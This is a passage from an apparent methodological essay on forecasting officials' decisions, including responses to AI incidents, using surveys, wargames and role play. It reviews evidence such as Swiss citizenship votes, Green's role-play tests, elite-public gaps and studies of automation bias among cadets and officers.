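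People who doubted that their answers mattered were far too negative in Middleborough but too positive in Tucson and Tennessee. This fits the theory, which predicts no particular direction when *p* is zero. A simpler explanation for the Middleborough result is that people who distrust the town government may both dislike paying it more tax and doubt that it listens to surveys. Excluding the doubters did not improve the overall forecast. The full sample's forecast of 50.7% was about 3 points from the real result, and the forecast without doubters was about 4 points away. But excluding them reduced the average error for the town's six precincts from about 6 points to about 4.

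### Warnings and follow-up questions

Researchers who cannot make a survey consequential have tried other ways to reduce the bias. One method is to warn respondents about it before they answer, typically by explaining that more people say yes in surveys than would vote yes if they had to pay. Economists call this warning a cheap talk script. Another method is to ask people how certain they are of their answer and count an uncertain yes as a no.

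The invented example of the wildlife charity shows how the certainty method works. Of 100 people, 40 said they would give money, but only 16 of a similar 100 gave any. Suppose the researcher asks the 40 to rate their certainty from 0 to 10, and 25 choose 7 or higher, 16 choose 8 or higher, and 9 choose 9 or higher. Counting only answers of 8 or higher matches the 16 who gave, while a cutoff of 7 makes the estimate too high and a cutoff of 9 makes it too low. The researcher can identify the right cutoff only by knowing how many people really gave.

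Penn and Hu's (2023) meta-analysis of such studies, *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found that certainty questions reduce hypothetical bias more effectively than cheap talk. It found strong evidence that these questions can remove the bias completely, and that they can also overcorrect. Their effect can depend on how researchers ask about value, how they collect the data and whether they also use other remedies. Penn and Hu call for more studies that compare the adjusted answers with binding choices.

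*Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*, by Little, Broadbent and Berrens, uses a different measure, the probability that a study reports a statistically significant gap between hypothetical and real answers. Such a gap appeared in 61% of 225 comparisons. In the paper's preliminary estimates, certainty adjustments lowered the probability of a gap by 68 percentage points and cheap talk by 44. Referendum questions about public goods, the format Carson and Groves recommend, lowered it by 31 points compared with yes-or-no questions about buying private goods. Choice experiments, which ask people to choose between options with several attributes, made no significant difference. But a study can fail to find a significant gap because its sample is small, so the measure shows only roughly how well each remedy works.

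Carson and Groves dislike cheap talk, a script that tells respondents that others say yes too often. A respondent who hears this may wonder whether the product is poor or whether other people will avoid paying, and change her answer for those reasons. Carson and Groves prefer a gentler script that reminds people to check whether they can afford to pay. They also complain that researchers tend to count anything that lowers the estimates as a success.

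That complaint also applies to certainty adjustments, since turning an uncertain yes into a no can only reduce the share of yes answers. In Middleborough, where the survey's estimate was already slightly too low, the adjustment would have made the forecast worse. Researchers who survey officials about AI usually have no real decisions to compare with the answers, so they can't use them to choose a cutoff or to tell whether the answers are too high.

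### Swiss citizenship votes

The best-known evidence for choice-based formats comes from the Swiss study by Hainmueller and colleagues, which used voters' real decisions on thousands of immigrants as its benchmark. The researchers knew almost exactly what information voters had because it came from the official leaflets, and their survey used the same attributes: sex, country of origin, age, years in Switzerland, education, language skills and integration.

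In the real votes, origin mattered far more than anything else. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. High education reduced the chance of rejection by about 3 points, and sex, age and length of residence had almost no effect.

The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of five survey designs, each with ten decisions. In the single vignette, respondents read a paragraph about one applicant, much like the leaflet, and accepted or rejected that person. In the paired vignette, they read two such paragraphs and decided on both applicants. Two conjoint designs described one or two applicants in a table instead of paragraphs. The last design also showed two applicants in a table but forced respondents to choose one. A separate sample of students and staff at a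 university in Zurich also answered the forced-choice version.

The table shows how far each design's 21 estimated effects were from the real ones, in percentage points. The last column gives the correlation between each design's predicted rejection rates for the actual applicants and their rejection rates in the real votes. Even a model fitted to the votes themselves reached a correlation of only 0.58.

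| Design | Average gap | Largest gap | Correlation with real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 0.29 |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.34 |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 0.26 |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 0.29 |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.13 |

The average gaps make all the designs look somewhat more accurate than they were, because most of the real effects were close to zero and a survey that found no effects would have matched most of them. Such a survey would have missed the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. The single vignette also missed it, finding no effect of origin that was statistically distinguishable from zero, while the paired conjoint reproduced it almost exactly.

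The single vignette looked most like the leaflet, so its failure surprised the researchers. They think respondents put less effort into it. In that design, 72% of respondents accepted all ten applicants, compared with 56% in the paired conjoint, and accepting everyone shows no sensitivity to origin or anything else. Respondents who saw pairs spent about 60% longer on their decisions but did not complain more about the survey's length or difficulty. The study was not designed to prove this explanation, but it should concern anyone who uses the common method of showing each person one story at a time, as in the invented survey of officials about the bank's payments.

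Asking the right people mattered even more. The forced-choice design had worked fairly well with citizens of the municipalities that had held the votes. Under the same design, the university sample showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, and a large penalty for German and Austrian applicants that real voters had not imposed.

The test was hard because the researchers ran the survey in 2014, more than ten years after the last of the votes, and asked about discrimination, which respondents might have wanted to hide. In other ways it was unusually easy, because voting was much like completing a survey. A Swiss voter decided alone and in private, from a short written profile, by marking yes or no. Voting took little time, and nobody negotiated with the voter or asked for a justification. Kmetty and Stefkovics cite psychological theory and research suggesting that intentions predict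 behaviour better when people have control over the action and run little personal risk, as the voters did. This was less true of the German employers whose survey answers did not reveal the penalty for Turkish names, since inviting an applicant commits a firm to an interview and perhaps to a hire.

The votes still had serious consequences for the applicants and their towns. Teppei Yamamoto, one of the researchers, told MIT News in *Explaining what voters try to hide* that the voters "had a real incentive to choose the answer they believed in." The survey respondents had no such incentive, because the votes were long over and their answers could not make anyone a citizen. By Carson and Groves's reasoning, the respondents' answers should have been uninformative, yet the paired conjoint recovered the effects well. It seems that people will often report how they weigh one attribute against another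 even when their answers have no consequences.

Some researchers have concluded more from such work than the study supports. *International climate adaptation assistance*, a conjoint study of Swiss public opinion, states that validation work has shown the method to closely replicate the outcomes of popular votes. Hainmueller and colleagues showed this for the effects of attributes, but their best design predicted barely more than half the actual number of rejections.

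### When an answer about AI might matter

Whether consequentiality helps with surveys about AI depends on who runs the survey and why. Suppose a ministry has drafted a rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents within three days, and asks its own inspectors whether to adopt it. An inspector knows that the drafting team will read the results. She cares about the outcome because she would have to process the reports, and that extra work is her *t*. If she also expects each additional yes to make the ministry more likely to adopt the rule, all four conditions hold and she has a reason to answer truthfully.

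In an academic survey on the same subject, however, the inspector could reasonably assume that her answers would have no influence, because the results may appear in a journal two years later, after the ministry has decided. Carson and Groves think it implausible that anyone would pay for a survey that the agency was clearly going to ignore, but this argument is more convincing for surveys that governments commission than for those that researchers run to publish.

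A question about an imagined crisis fits the theory worst. If a researcher asks officials whether they would suspend a model after an accident, no actual proposal depends on their answers. The officials will decide afresh if the accident happens, so their answers have no direct influence on that decision. The answers may still influence other things, which gives officials a reason to misreport.

Suppose an official would not suspend the model, because he thinks hospitals and banks depend on it too much. He also expects AI companies to take more care if newspapers report that most officials would suspend it. If preventing an accident is worth $100 million to the country, and his answer lowers the chance of an accident by one in a million, then saying he would suspend the model is worth $100 to the country, and it commits him to nothing. The more attention he expects the survey to get, the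 stronger his reason to give a false answer.

Numerical questions invite exaggeration too. Suppose ten experts estimate the probability of a serious AI accident within five years, and the researcher publishes the average. One expert believes it is 10% and expects the other nine to average 5%. If she is right about the others and answers honestly, the published average will be 5.5%. To raise it to 10%, she would have to answer 55%. Publishing the median would remove most of this temptation, because if at least six of the others answer below 10%, the median is the same whether she says 10% or 55%.

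Questions with several options cause a further problem, because respondents may pick their second favourite based on what they think others will choose. Suppose an official can choose between no new rules, a licensing scheme and a complete ban on the most capable models. If he favours a ban but thinks it has no chance, he may choose licensing to defeat the option of no new rules, and the researcher would count him as a supporter of licensing. Carson and Groves expect this kind of answer in choice experiments generally. The design that did best in Switzerland reduces the problem by presenting two applicants but letting respondents accept or reject each of them.

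People do answer strategically when the opportunity is obvious. In some of the Tucson groups, Carson and colleagues changed the rules so that if the group voted yes but the die made the vote non-binding, everyone got the ticket stub free. With a 20% chance of having to pay the $10 price, a group that voted yes would get the stubs for an average of $2 each, so someone who valued one at $5 should vote yes even though he would never pay $10. The change raised the share voting yes from 44% to 71%. When the chance of having to pay was 80%, it raised the share from 41% to 58%.

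Fewer people seem to misreport their preferences when the opportunity to gain from it is less obvious. In the Quebec group that paid nothing, only one person in 55 reported changing a vote because of how others might vote. Vossler and colleagues suspect that the task was too complex, and the policy process too opaque, for participants to see how they could gain by misreporting. But they warn that their results may not hold for hotly debated topics, on which people have entrenched views or distrust the policymakers' aims. AI regulation is often such a topic. Officials and company lobbyists, whose answers are most likely to matter, also understand the policy process much better than the Quebec volunteers did, so they are better placed to gain by misreporting.

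Strategic answers can still be informative if the researcher can work out the direction of the bias. If officials have reasons to sound tougher than they are, and only 20% say they would suspend a model, the real share is probably no higher than that. A forecaster would learn much less if 80% said so. Researchers can also ask respondents how much influence they expect the survey to have, as Vossler and colleagues did, or tell a random half that a ministry will receive the results and see whether their answers differ from the other half's.

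None of this helps when respondents do not know what they would do. The formula assumes that respondents know what a policy is worth to them, which is reasonable for a tax that costs $20 a year. But an official who has never had to shut down a system that hospitals rely on may sincerely mispredict what he would do.

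## The case for wargames and role play over questionnaires

In the invented survey about the bank's payments, officials had no colleagues to persuade, and the company did not respond to their answers. Advocates of wargames and role play think that colleagues, opponents and time pressure strongly influence what people choose, so they prefer watching people act in a simulated crisis to asking them to imagine one.

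In *Role Playing*, a chapter in a forecasting handbook, Armstrong (2001) explains why conflicts are hard to predict by thought alone. When one side makes a proposal, a forecaster has to predict the other side's reaction, then the reply to that reaction, and so on until the two sides reach a decision. A forecaster who predicts each reaction correctly 80% of the time would have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting four in a row right. Role players see the reactions instead of having to predict them, but those reactions come from stand-ins who may behave differently from the real parties.

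### How a wargame runs

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues define a wargame by four features: human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players do. Tecott (2022), reviewing their paper in *Article Review 157*, notes that a wargame in this sense need not involve war and could deal with a natural disaster or a business negotiation.

A game about the bank might have three teams, playing the ministry, the AI company and the bank. The organisers give each team a description of the incident, a list of possible actions and some private information. The company's team, for example, might know that an older version of the model still works. For the first move, each team has half an hour to agree on an action and write it down.

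The teams hand their actions to a control group, which military gamers call the white cell, and it decides what happens next. If the ministry has ordered a suspension and the company has moved its customers to the older version, the white cell might rule that most payments resume but two hospitals that also rely on the model lose their booking systems. It tells the teams, and they move again. Observers record the discussions, and after a few moves the organisers stop the game and ask the players to explain their choices.

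*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) lists models among the standard elements of a wargame. A model here is a method, such as a set of equations, for working out the results of the players' moves. Not all adjudicators use one. Tecott says that those short of time sometimes make rough guesses.

Some formats are simpler. In a seminar wargame, players respond to a prepared scenario and have no opposing team. In a role-played negotiation, the parties meet face to face, and whatever they agree is the outcome, so nobody needs to adjudicate.

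Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, distinguish games that teach, games that explore a problem, and games that collect data to answer a specific question. Most traditional defence games are exploratory, but Goldblum and Reddie say designers and players tend to believe these games also show what would generally happen.

### The argument for realism

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues base their case on ecological validity, the extent to which behaviour in a test matches behaviour in the real world. They argue that games immerse people more deeply than other methods do, and that expert players resemble real decision-makers more closely than typical survey respondents do. Players also have to deal with one another and with the consequences of their own earlier decisions.

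Interaction and consequences are the easiest of these advantages to defend, because they are harder for a questionnaire to supply. Access to experts is a weaker advantage, since surveys can recruit experts too, and the best evidence that role play predicts real decisions comes mostly from students. It is also unclear how much immersion matters. Armstrong found little evidence that elaborate staging makes role play more accurate, and advised researchers to spend the money on more sessions instead.

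Tecott welcomes the method but points out that a game can be more realistic than a survey and still not be realistic enough. If a scenario involves the destruction of cities, it is a leap to assume that players think as policymakers would with millions of real lives at stake.

### Shooting down a drone

In most wargames, all the players face the same situation, so nobody can tell which feature of it caused their decisions. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) solved this problem by combining a game with an experiment to test whether a country retaliates less when an enemy shoots down a drone instead of a crewed aircraft.

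He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams, each playing an American military planning cell. They read about Dakastan, a fictional US ally, and its hostile neighbour Katunia, which had just shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a similar aircraft whose crew of four had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for its commander.

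None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, and all three teams that lost a crew did. This split is unlikely to arise by chance, even with only seven teams. Suppose the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes in any case. There are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven, so the probability that random assignment would put exactly those three in the group that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

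The recorded discussions help explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or shows of force. On one team that had lost a crew, an officer argued repeatedly for moving forces into position before using any, but his teammates overruled him and the team chose to strike a single missile site. A survey would have recorded his preference and theirs separately, without showing which prevailed.

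Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers in a survey. They too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. The agreement makes the small game more credible but weakens the claim that researchers need games, since an ordinary vignette experiment found the same effect. However, the game revealed options that the survey left out. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site, whereas two of the teams that lost a crew planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

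Real events fit the finding. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg knew of these events when he wrote the paper, so they don't test it. A better test came in June 2019, five months after *Game of Drones* (2019) described his games. Iran shot down an American drone that cost $130 million, about thirty times as much as a Predator, and the United States responded with a cyberattack and no airstrike. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the absence of a wider war to the aircraft being a drone.

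One correct case is weak evidence that wargames predict real decisions, and Lin-Greenberg writes that they "are not predictive". He also left out an opposing team to avoid adjudicating between two sides, so Katunia never responded to the players. Advocates count a responsive opponent among the main advantages of games. Without one, the game measured only the first act of retaliation, not how the conflict might escalate afterward.

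### When a game and a survey disagree

SIGNAL, the game that Letchford and colleagues built, does include opponents. Three players each run a fictional country, on a board or online. They trade, make alliances, threaten one another and fight, and the rules fix the cost and effect of every action. Its designers gave players tailored nuclear weapons, such as precise, low-yield ones, in some games but not in others, to test whether these weapons make nuclear war more likely. People have played SIGNAL hundreds of times, so the researchers can analyse the results statistically.

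In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum compared the game with a survey experiment based on situations from it. The presence of tailored weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but this effect was weaker in the game, possibly because players have to deal with the response to a nuclear strike and survey respondents don't. If the game is closer to reality, the survey exaggerated the effect, much as surveys exaggerated how severely voters punish corrupt politicians. But there has been no nuclear war between countries with such weapons, so nobody can say which result is right.

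*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a larger study by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), used a wargame with 580 players to test rival theories about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. Some theorists expect a country that is unsure whether hackers have compromised its weapons to attack before it loses them, and others expect uncertainty to make it cautious. In the games, fear about cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive for a pre-emptive strike. As with SIGNAL, there is no real case to compare this result with.

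### Green's forecasting tests

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested role play on real disputes whose outcomes were already known. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) and *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), he disguised the names and compared role play with other ways of predicting what the parties had decided. The disputes included a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, a takeover battle between telephone companies, and a 1975 confrontation between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. Some of the disputes and role-play results came from earlier work by Armstrong.

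The role players were mostly university students. Each read a description of one role and then an account of the dispute. In the nurses' dispute, groups of five played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator, who stepped in if the sides had not agreed within 30 minutes. Players wore name badges and had to stay in character, but could otherwise improvise. Most groups had an hour or less. At the end, the players chose from a short list the decision that matched their group's. If they had run out of time, they chose the decision they thought the group would have reached.

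Other students read the same material and picked the decision they thought most likely, without role-playing. Green also sent the material to experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, and 23 of them made forecasts. A forecast counted as correct if it matched the real decision. In one dispute, a vaguer option earned half a point.

The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the score that random guessing from the list would achieve.

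| Dispute | Guessing | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
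| Water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The averages cover 354 forecasts by students using their own judgment, 101 by game theorists and 105 by role-playing groups. Role play did better than the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. Green also compared each method's most common forecast for each dispute. Role play's was right in seven of the eight, and the game theorists' in three.

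Scoring forecasts only by whether they picked the right option is crude, because a wrong forecast can still be useful. If someone predicts a short strike and a long one follows, the employer has had some warning. Green therefore asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. Role-play forecasts averaged 6.6, game theorists' forecasts 4.3 and random choices 4.1.

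The results contradicted what most people surveyed had expected. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate each method would be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for novices who role-played.

Acting out a dispute seems to predict decisions better than thinking about it from the other side's point of view. For *Role Thinking*, 27 postgraduates at a naval school and 103 less experienced students considered how each party in nine disputes would see the situation, and then predicted the decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the others 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who played the roles in the same disputes were right 60% of the time.

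Experts can also forecast disputes better by comparing them with similar past cases. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, found that experts who did this systematically were right 46% of the time, against 32% for experts who relied on judgment alone. Those who could think of at least two similar cases, and had direct experience of the closest one, reached 60%. They were as accurate as the role players, but few forecasters will have such experience to draw on in a new kind of crisis.

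### How far to trust the 62%

Eight disputes are a small sample, and Green did not pick them at random. Armstrong warned that researchers who use past events may choose interesting ones that would have surprised experts, which would make unaided judgment look worse than it usually is. The table suggests this may have happened. In the first three disputes, students using unaided judgment did about half as well as guessing would have, or worse, which probably means the outcomes were unusual. But role play also led in the disputes over water and nurses' pay, which outsiders found easiest to predict.

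Excluding one dispute also increased role play's advantage. Green's first paper included a sixth dispute, about whether a drug company would keep selling a harmful drug, which game theorists predicted correctly 84% of the time and role players 76%. Green later dropped the case because the consumers affected by the drug took no part in the role play, so the parties never interacted. That is a reasonable ground, but he adopted it after seeing the results. With the case restored, the average for game theorists rises from 31% to 37% and for role play from 62% to 63%, so role play's advantage shrinks but remains large.

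The list of possible decisions made the task easier than real forecasting. For six of the eight disputes, the list was compiled after the dispute had ended, so it could include the actual decision. A forecaster during a crisis may leave out the option the parties eventually choose. Whoever describes a finished dispute may also emphasise details that turned out to be important.

The test is also better evidence about game theorists than about game theory. Green found no evidence that they built formal models, and many spent less than 40 minutes on a dispute. Those who had more experience or took longer did no better.

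Nearly all of this evidence comes from two advocates of role play, Green and Armstrong. Green wrote in 2005 that he could find no comparisons of reasonable forecasting methods for such decisions beyond their own. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, a commentary on Green's first paper, Armstrong concluded that the design had favoured game theory and that the true advantage of role play was probably larger. An independent team that chose its own disputes might have judged differently.

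Green asked outsiders what other people had decided. A survey of officials asks them what they themselves would do, and they know their own aims and constraints better than any student does. The failure of role thinking suggests that imagining a conflict is a poor substitute for taking part in one, but these studies lack the comparison most relevant to vignettes, because nobody asked the real nurses and managers, before the talks began, what they would settle for.

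### Warnings that leaders ignored

Drawing on a book by the journalist David Halberstam, Armstrong reports that high-ranking American officers used role play during the Vietnam War to test the strategy of bombing North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail to achieve its military aims, that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and that not bombing would be better than either. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing, and it failed.

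The games correctly predicted what the strategy would achieve, but they were no guide to what the president would decide, since he did not follow the officers' findings. People also remember this case because the warning came true, so a fair assessment would have to include military games that gave false alarms or missed real dangers.

In 1999 the New Zealand government split up a state electricity generator, and executives at Contact Energy, a private competitor, played the managers of the new companies to see how the market would behave. The results were so different from what the executives believed would and should happen that they ignored them. A Contact Energy manager later told Green that the role play had "already foretold the future".

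Researchers have also used old wargames to study decisions that leaders have hardly ever had to make. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so real cases cannot show much about how today's officials would decide. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly used archives of American wargames to study why the officials playing them held back from using nuclear weapons. Letchford and colleagues find such work valuable, but point out that organisers almost never repeated a game with the same scenario and starting conditions. Researchers therefore cannot test whether a difference between two games is due to chance.

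The purpose of the original games also matters. Tecott gives the example of designers who want players to leave with a healthier fear that conventional fighting could turn nuclear. They may make quite different choices from researchers who want to measure how often that happens. Players' restraint in a game designed to teach that fear might reflect the game's purpose.

### Objections to wargames

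The white cell has a lot of influence over a game and little supervision. Tecott says that adjudicators sometimes push a game in the direction they want without acknowledging it. Goldblum and Reddie worry that, in the worst case, a game could produce the result its sponsor needs to justify a weapons programme. In the game about the bank, the white cell's ruling that two hospitals lost their booking systems would probably make the ministry lift its suspension. If the white cell ruled instead that the hospitals had coped, the suspension might last, so an observer could mistake the white cell's opinion for the ministry's behaviour.

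Researchers can limit adjudicators' influence, but doing so has drawbacks. Lin-Greenberg avoided adjudication by leaving out the opponent. SIGNAL replaces judgment with fixed rules, and its designers acknowledge that it lacks the immersion of a tactical wargame and the contact with professional policymakers that a seminar game offers. Green's role plays needed no adjudicators because the parties negotiated their own outcome, but that would not work for a battle or a cyberattack.

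Few wargames run more than once. If a crisis would escalate in 20% of cases, a single game has an 80% chance of ending peacefully, and officials who play it may conclude that there is little to fear. Even if they play ten times, they have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of never seeing escalation. Goldblum and Reddie describe a one-off game as showing a possible future, not necessarily the most likely one. They also want comparisons, because learning whether software that advises commanders makes nuclear escalation more likely would require repeated games with and without it. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* similarly urges governments to fund experimental wargames on how AI affects people who make nuclear decisions.

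Players also know that nobody will die. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that low stakes and short timelines may make them take more risks than they would in reality, but adds that officers generally take games seriously because they may one day conduct similar operations. Without real cases for comparison, it is hard to say how much knowing it is a game changes players' decisions. If it raises their willingness to strike equally in every version of a scenario, the game overstates that willingness, but the bias cancels out when the versions are compared, as a constant bias does in a survey.

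Researchers disagree about whether wargames can help predict decisions. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise designers to aim for realism rather than prediction, since a game can show that an action is plausible but not that it will happen. Tecott thinks this understates what wargames can do. If repeated games can show that a factor makes people more likely to retaliate, that finding should improve a forecast, even if it cannot establish what will happen in a given crisis.

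Armstrong goes further and treats the share of sessions with a given result as that result's probability. If managers' offer leads to a strike in four out of five role plays, he would forecast an 80% chance of a strike. He recommends about ten sessions. Eight strikes in ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%, and this range allows only for chance, not for any difference between the players and the real negotiators.

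Role play also seems to lose its advantage when many parties are involved. Students at Washington and Lee University held mock conventions to predict whom the party out of office would nominate for president, with participants playing states, interest groups and politicians. From 1908 to 1984, they were right 13 times out of 18. But in the 12 elections that also had opinion polls, the conventions and the polls were each right eight times. A crisis over a widely used AI model could involve several companies, regulators and governments, which would make it more like a convention than like a pay dispute between nurses and their managers.

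## Whether officials and officers answer differently from the public

Officials are hard to gather for a wargame, especially repeatedly, so researchers more often send them a questionnaire. An elite survey experiment is a vignette or conjoint experiment whose respondents are officials, politicians, military officers or other people close to real decisions. Such experiments may avoid the problem of asking the wrong people, as with the university sample in the Swiss study of citizenship votes. Choosing the right people isn't always enough, though, because the German recruiters' survey answers still missed the disadvantage of a Turkish name.

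Researchers have plenty of evidence on whether officials answer differently from ordinary citizens, but much less on whether officials' answers are closer to what officials do.

### The same experiment on two groups

*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, covers 26 studies in which researchers ran the same randomised experiment on ordinary people and on an elite group, such as politicians, civil servants or military officers. Kertzer compared each treatment's effect in the two groups. For example, if a company's self-reporting lowered support for suspending its AI model by 15 points among officials and by 11 among citizens, the gap would be 4 points.

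The studies contained 162 treatments, and the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant for 39 of them. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight of 162 tests would be significant even if the groups reacted identically. After Kertzer corrected for this, 19 significant differences remained, or 12% of the total.

Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of American leaders and the American public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers across the questions in each survey ranged from 0.38 to 0.80. When he adjusted for demographics, the correlations rose to between 0.76 and 0.90. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the kinds of people who become leaders, and less from the experience of holding office.

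In *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) reanalysed the experiments. They dropped 23 treatments that they thought did not belong, including twelve that tested whether a newspaper opinion piece changed readers' views on subjects it did not discuss. They also merged similar treatments from the same study, because many of the elite samples were small. Then they looked at how often the treatments changed anyone's answers.

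| Treatments | Number | Significant elite-public gap |
|---|---|---|
| All those in Kertzer's analysis | 162 | 12% |
| After dropping some and merging others | 90 | 23% |
| Those that changed the public's answers | 28 | 43% |
| Those that changed the elites' answers | 30 | 63% |

Most of the treatments had no detectable effect on either officials or citizens. When both groups ignore the same sentence in a vignette, their zero effects count as agreement in the meta-analysis, but this is little evidence that they would react alike to information that mattered to them. Guntermann and Lenz suspect that many respondents never took the information in. Researchers had reported checking this for only 13 treatments.

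The high percentages in the lower half of the table also need some caution. In a small sample of officials, a treatment is more likely to reach significance if chance has exaggerated its effect, and that exaggeration widens the gap between officials and the public. Guntermann and Lenz consider the numbers too small for strong conclusions.

Small samples can also hide real gaps. Suppose an experiment has 80 officials and 1,000 citizens, with each group split evenly between two versions of a story, and about half of each group favours suspension. The margin of error on the gap between the two groups' effects is then about 23 percentage points. If the true gap were 15 points, the experiment would detect it only about one time in four. Restricting the analysis to samples of more than 50 officials made little difference, but 50 is still a very small sample.

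The evidence is stronger on how people answer without any experimental treatment. Guntermann and Lenz compared control groups and found a correlation of 0.87 between the answers of elites and the public, without any demographic adjustment. When most citizens answer yes to a question, most officials tend to as well.

There are important exceptions. In one of the studies, by Steven Rosenzweig, citizens thought that voters would reject candidates who supported political violence, while elites thought violence might even help a candidate. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used paired surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public and found that the elites thought the public more isolationist than it was. An official might therefore give the same opinion as most citizens in a questionnaire and then act against it, wrongly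 believing that voters disagree. A survey that asks officials only for their own views would miss this.

### Aircraft, cadets and advice from a machine

Several researchers have run survey experiments on whether soldiers would trust AI, focusing mainly on two errors. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should have corrected it. Algorithm aversion is giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine.

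*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

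Respondents changed their answers 23% of the time. When an AI advised them, those with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer, with an estimated probability of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Respondents relied most on a well-tested human adviser, but when the adviser was still in testing, they preferred an AI to a human.

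Horowitz and Kahn were interested in military decisions but gave several reasons for asking the public. They cited Kertzer's work as evidence that citizens can often stand in for elites. They also noted that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and saw no reason to think these personnel would do it differently from anyone else.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 members of the earlier public sample who had been to university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of rounds and the public group in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting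 for differences between the groups. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, but it made almost no difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

The researchers suggest that military training, which at West Point includes courses on AI, may explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than chance, and so had good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

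The two surveys were also three years apart, with the public answering in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't matter much, since the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. The gap is harder to dismiss when the question is how much people trust AI.

Kahn and colleagues report almost no difference in algorithm aversion, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because they seem to include people who had no reason to change their answer. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any advice from the AI. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would therefore count as having rejected correct advice.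 Since the AI was right in about half the rounds, the highest possible figure was about 50%, and any two groups that usually kept their answers would have come close to it.

### Officers who rate weapons and approve strikes

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied a more senior group. In October 2023 he ran a conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, mostly aged 36 to 55. The US military draws its generals and admirals from such officers. They read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the technology's precision, its independence from human control and the number of civilian deaths.

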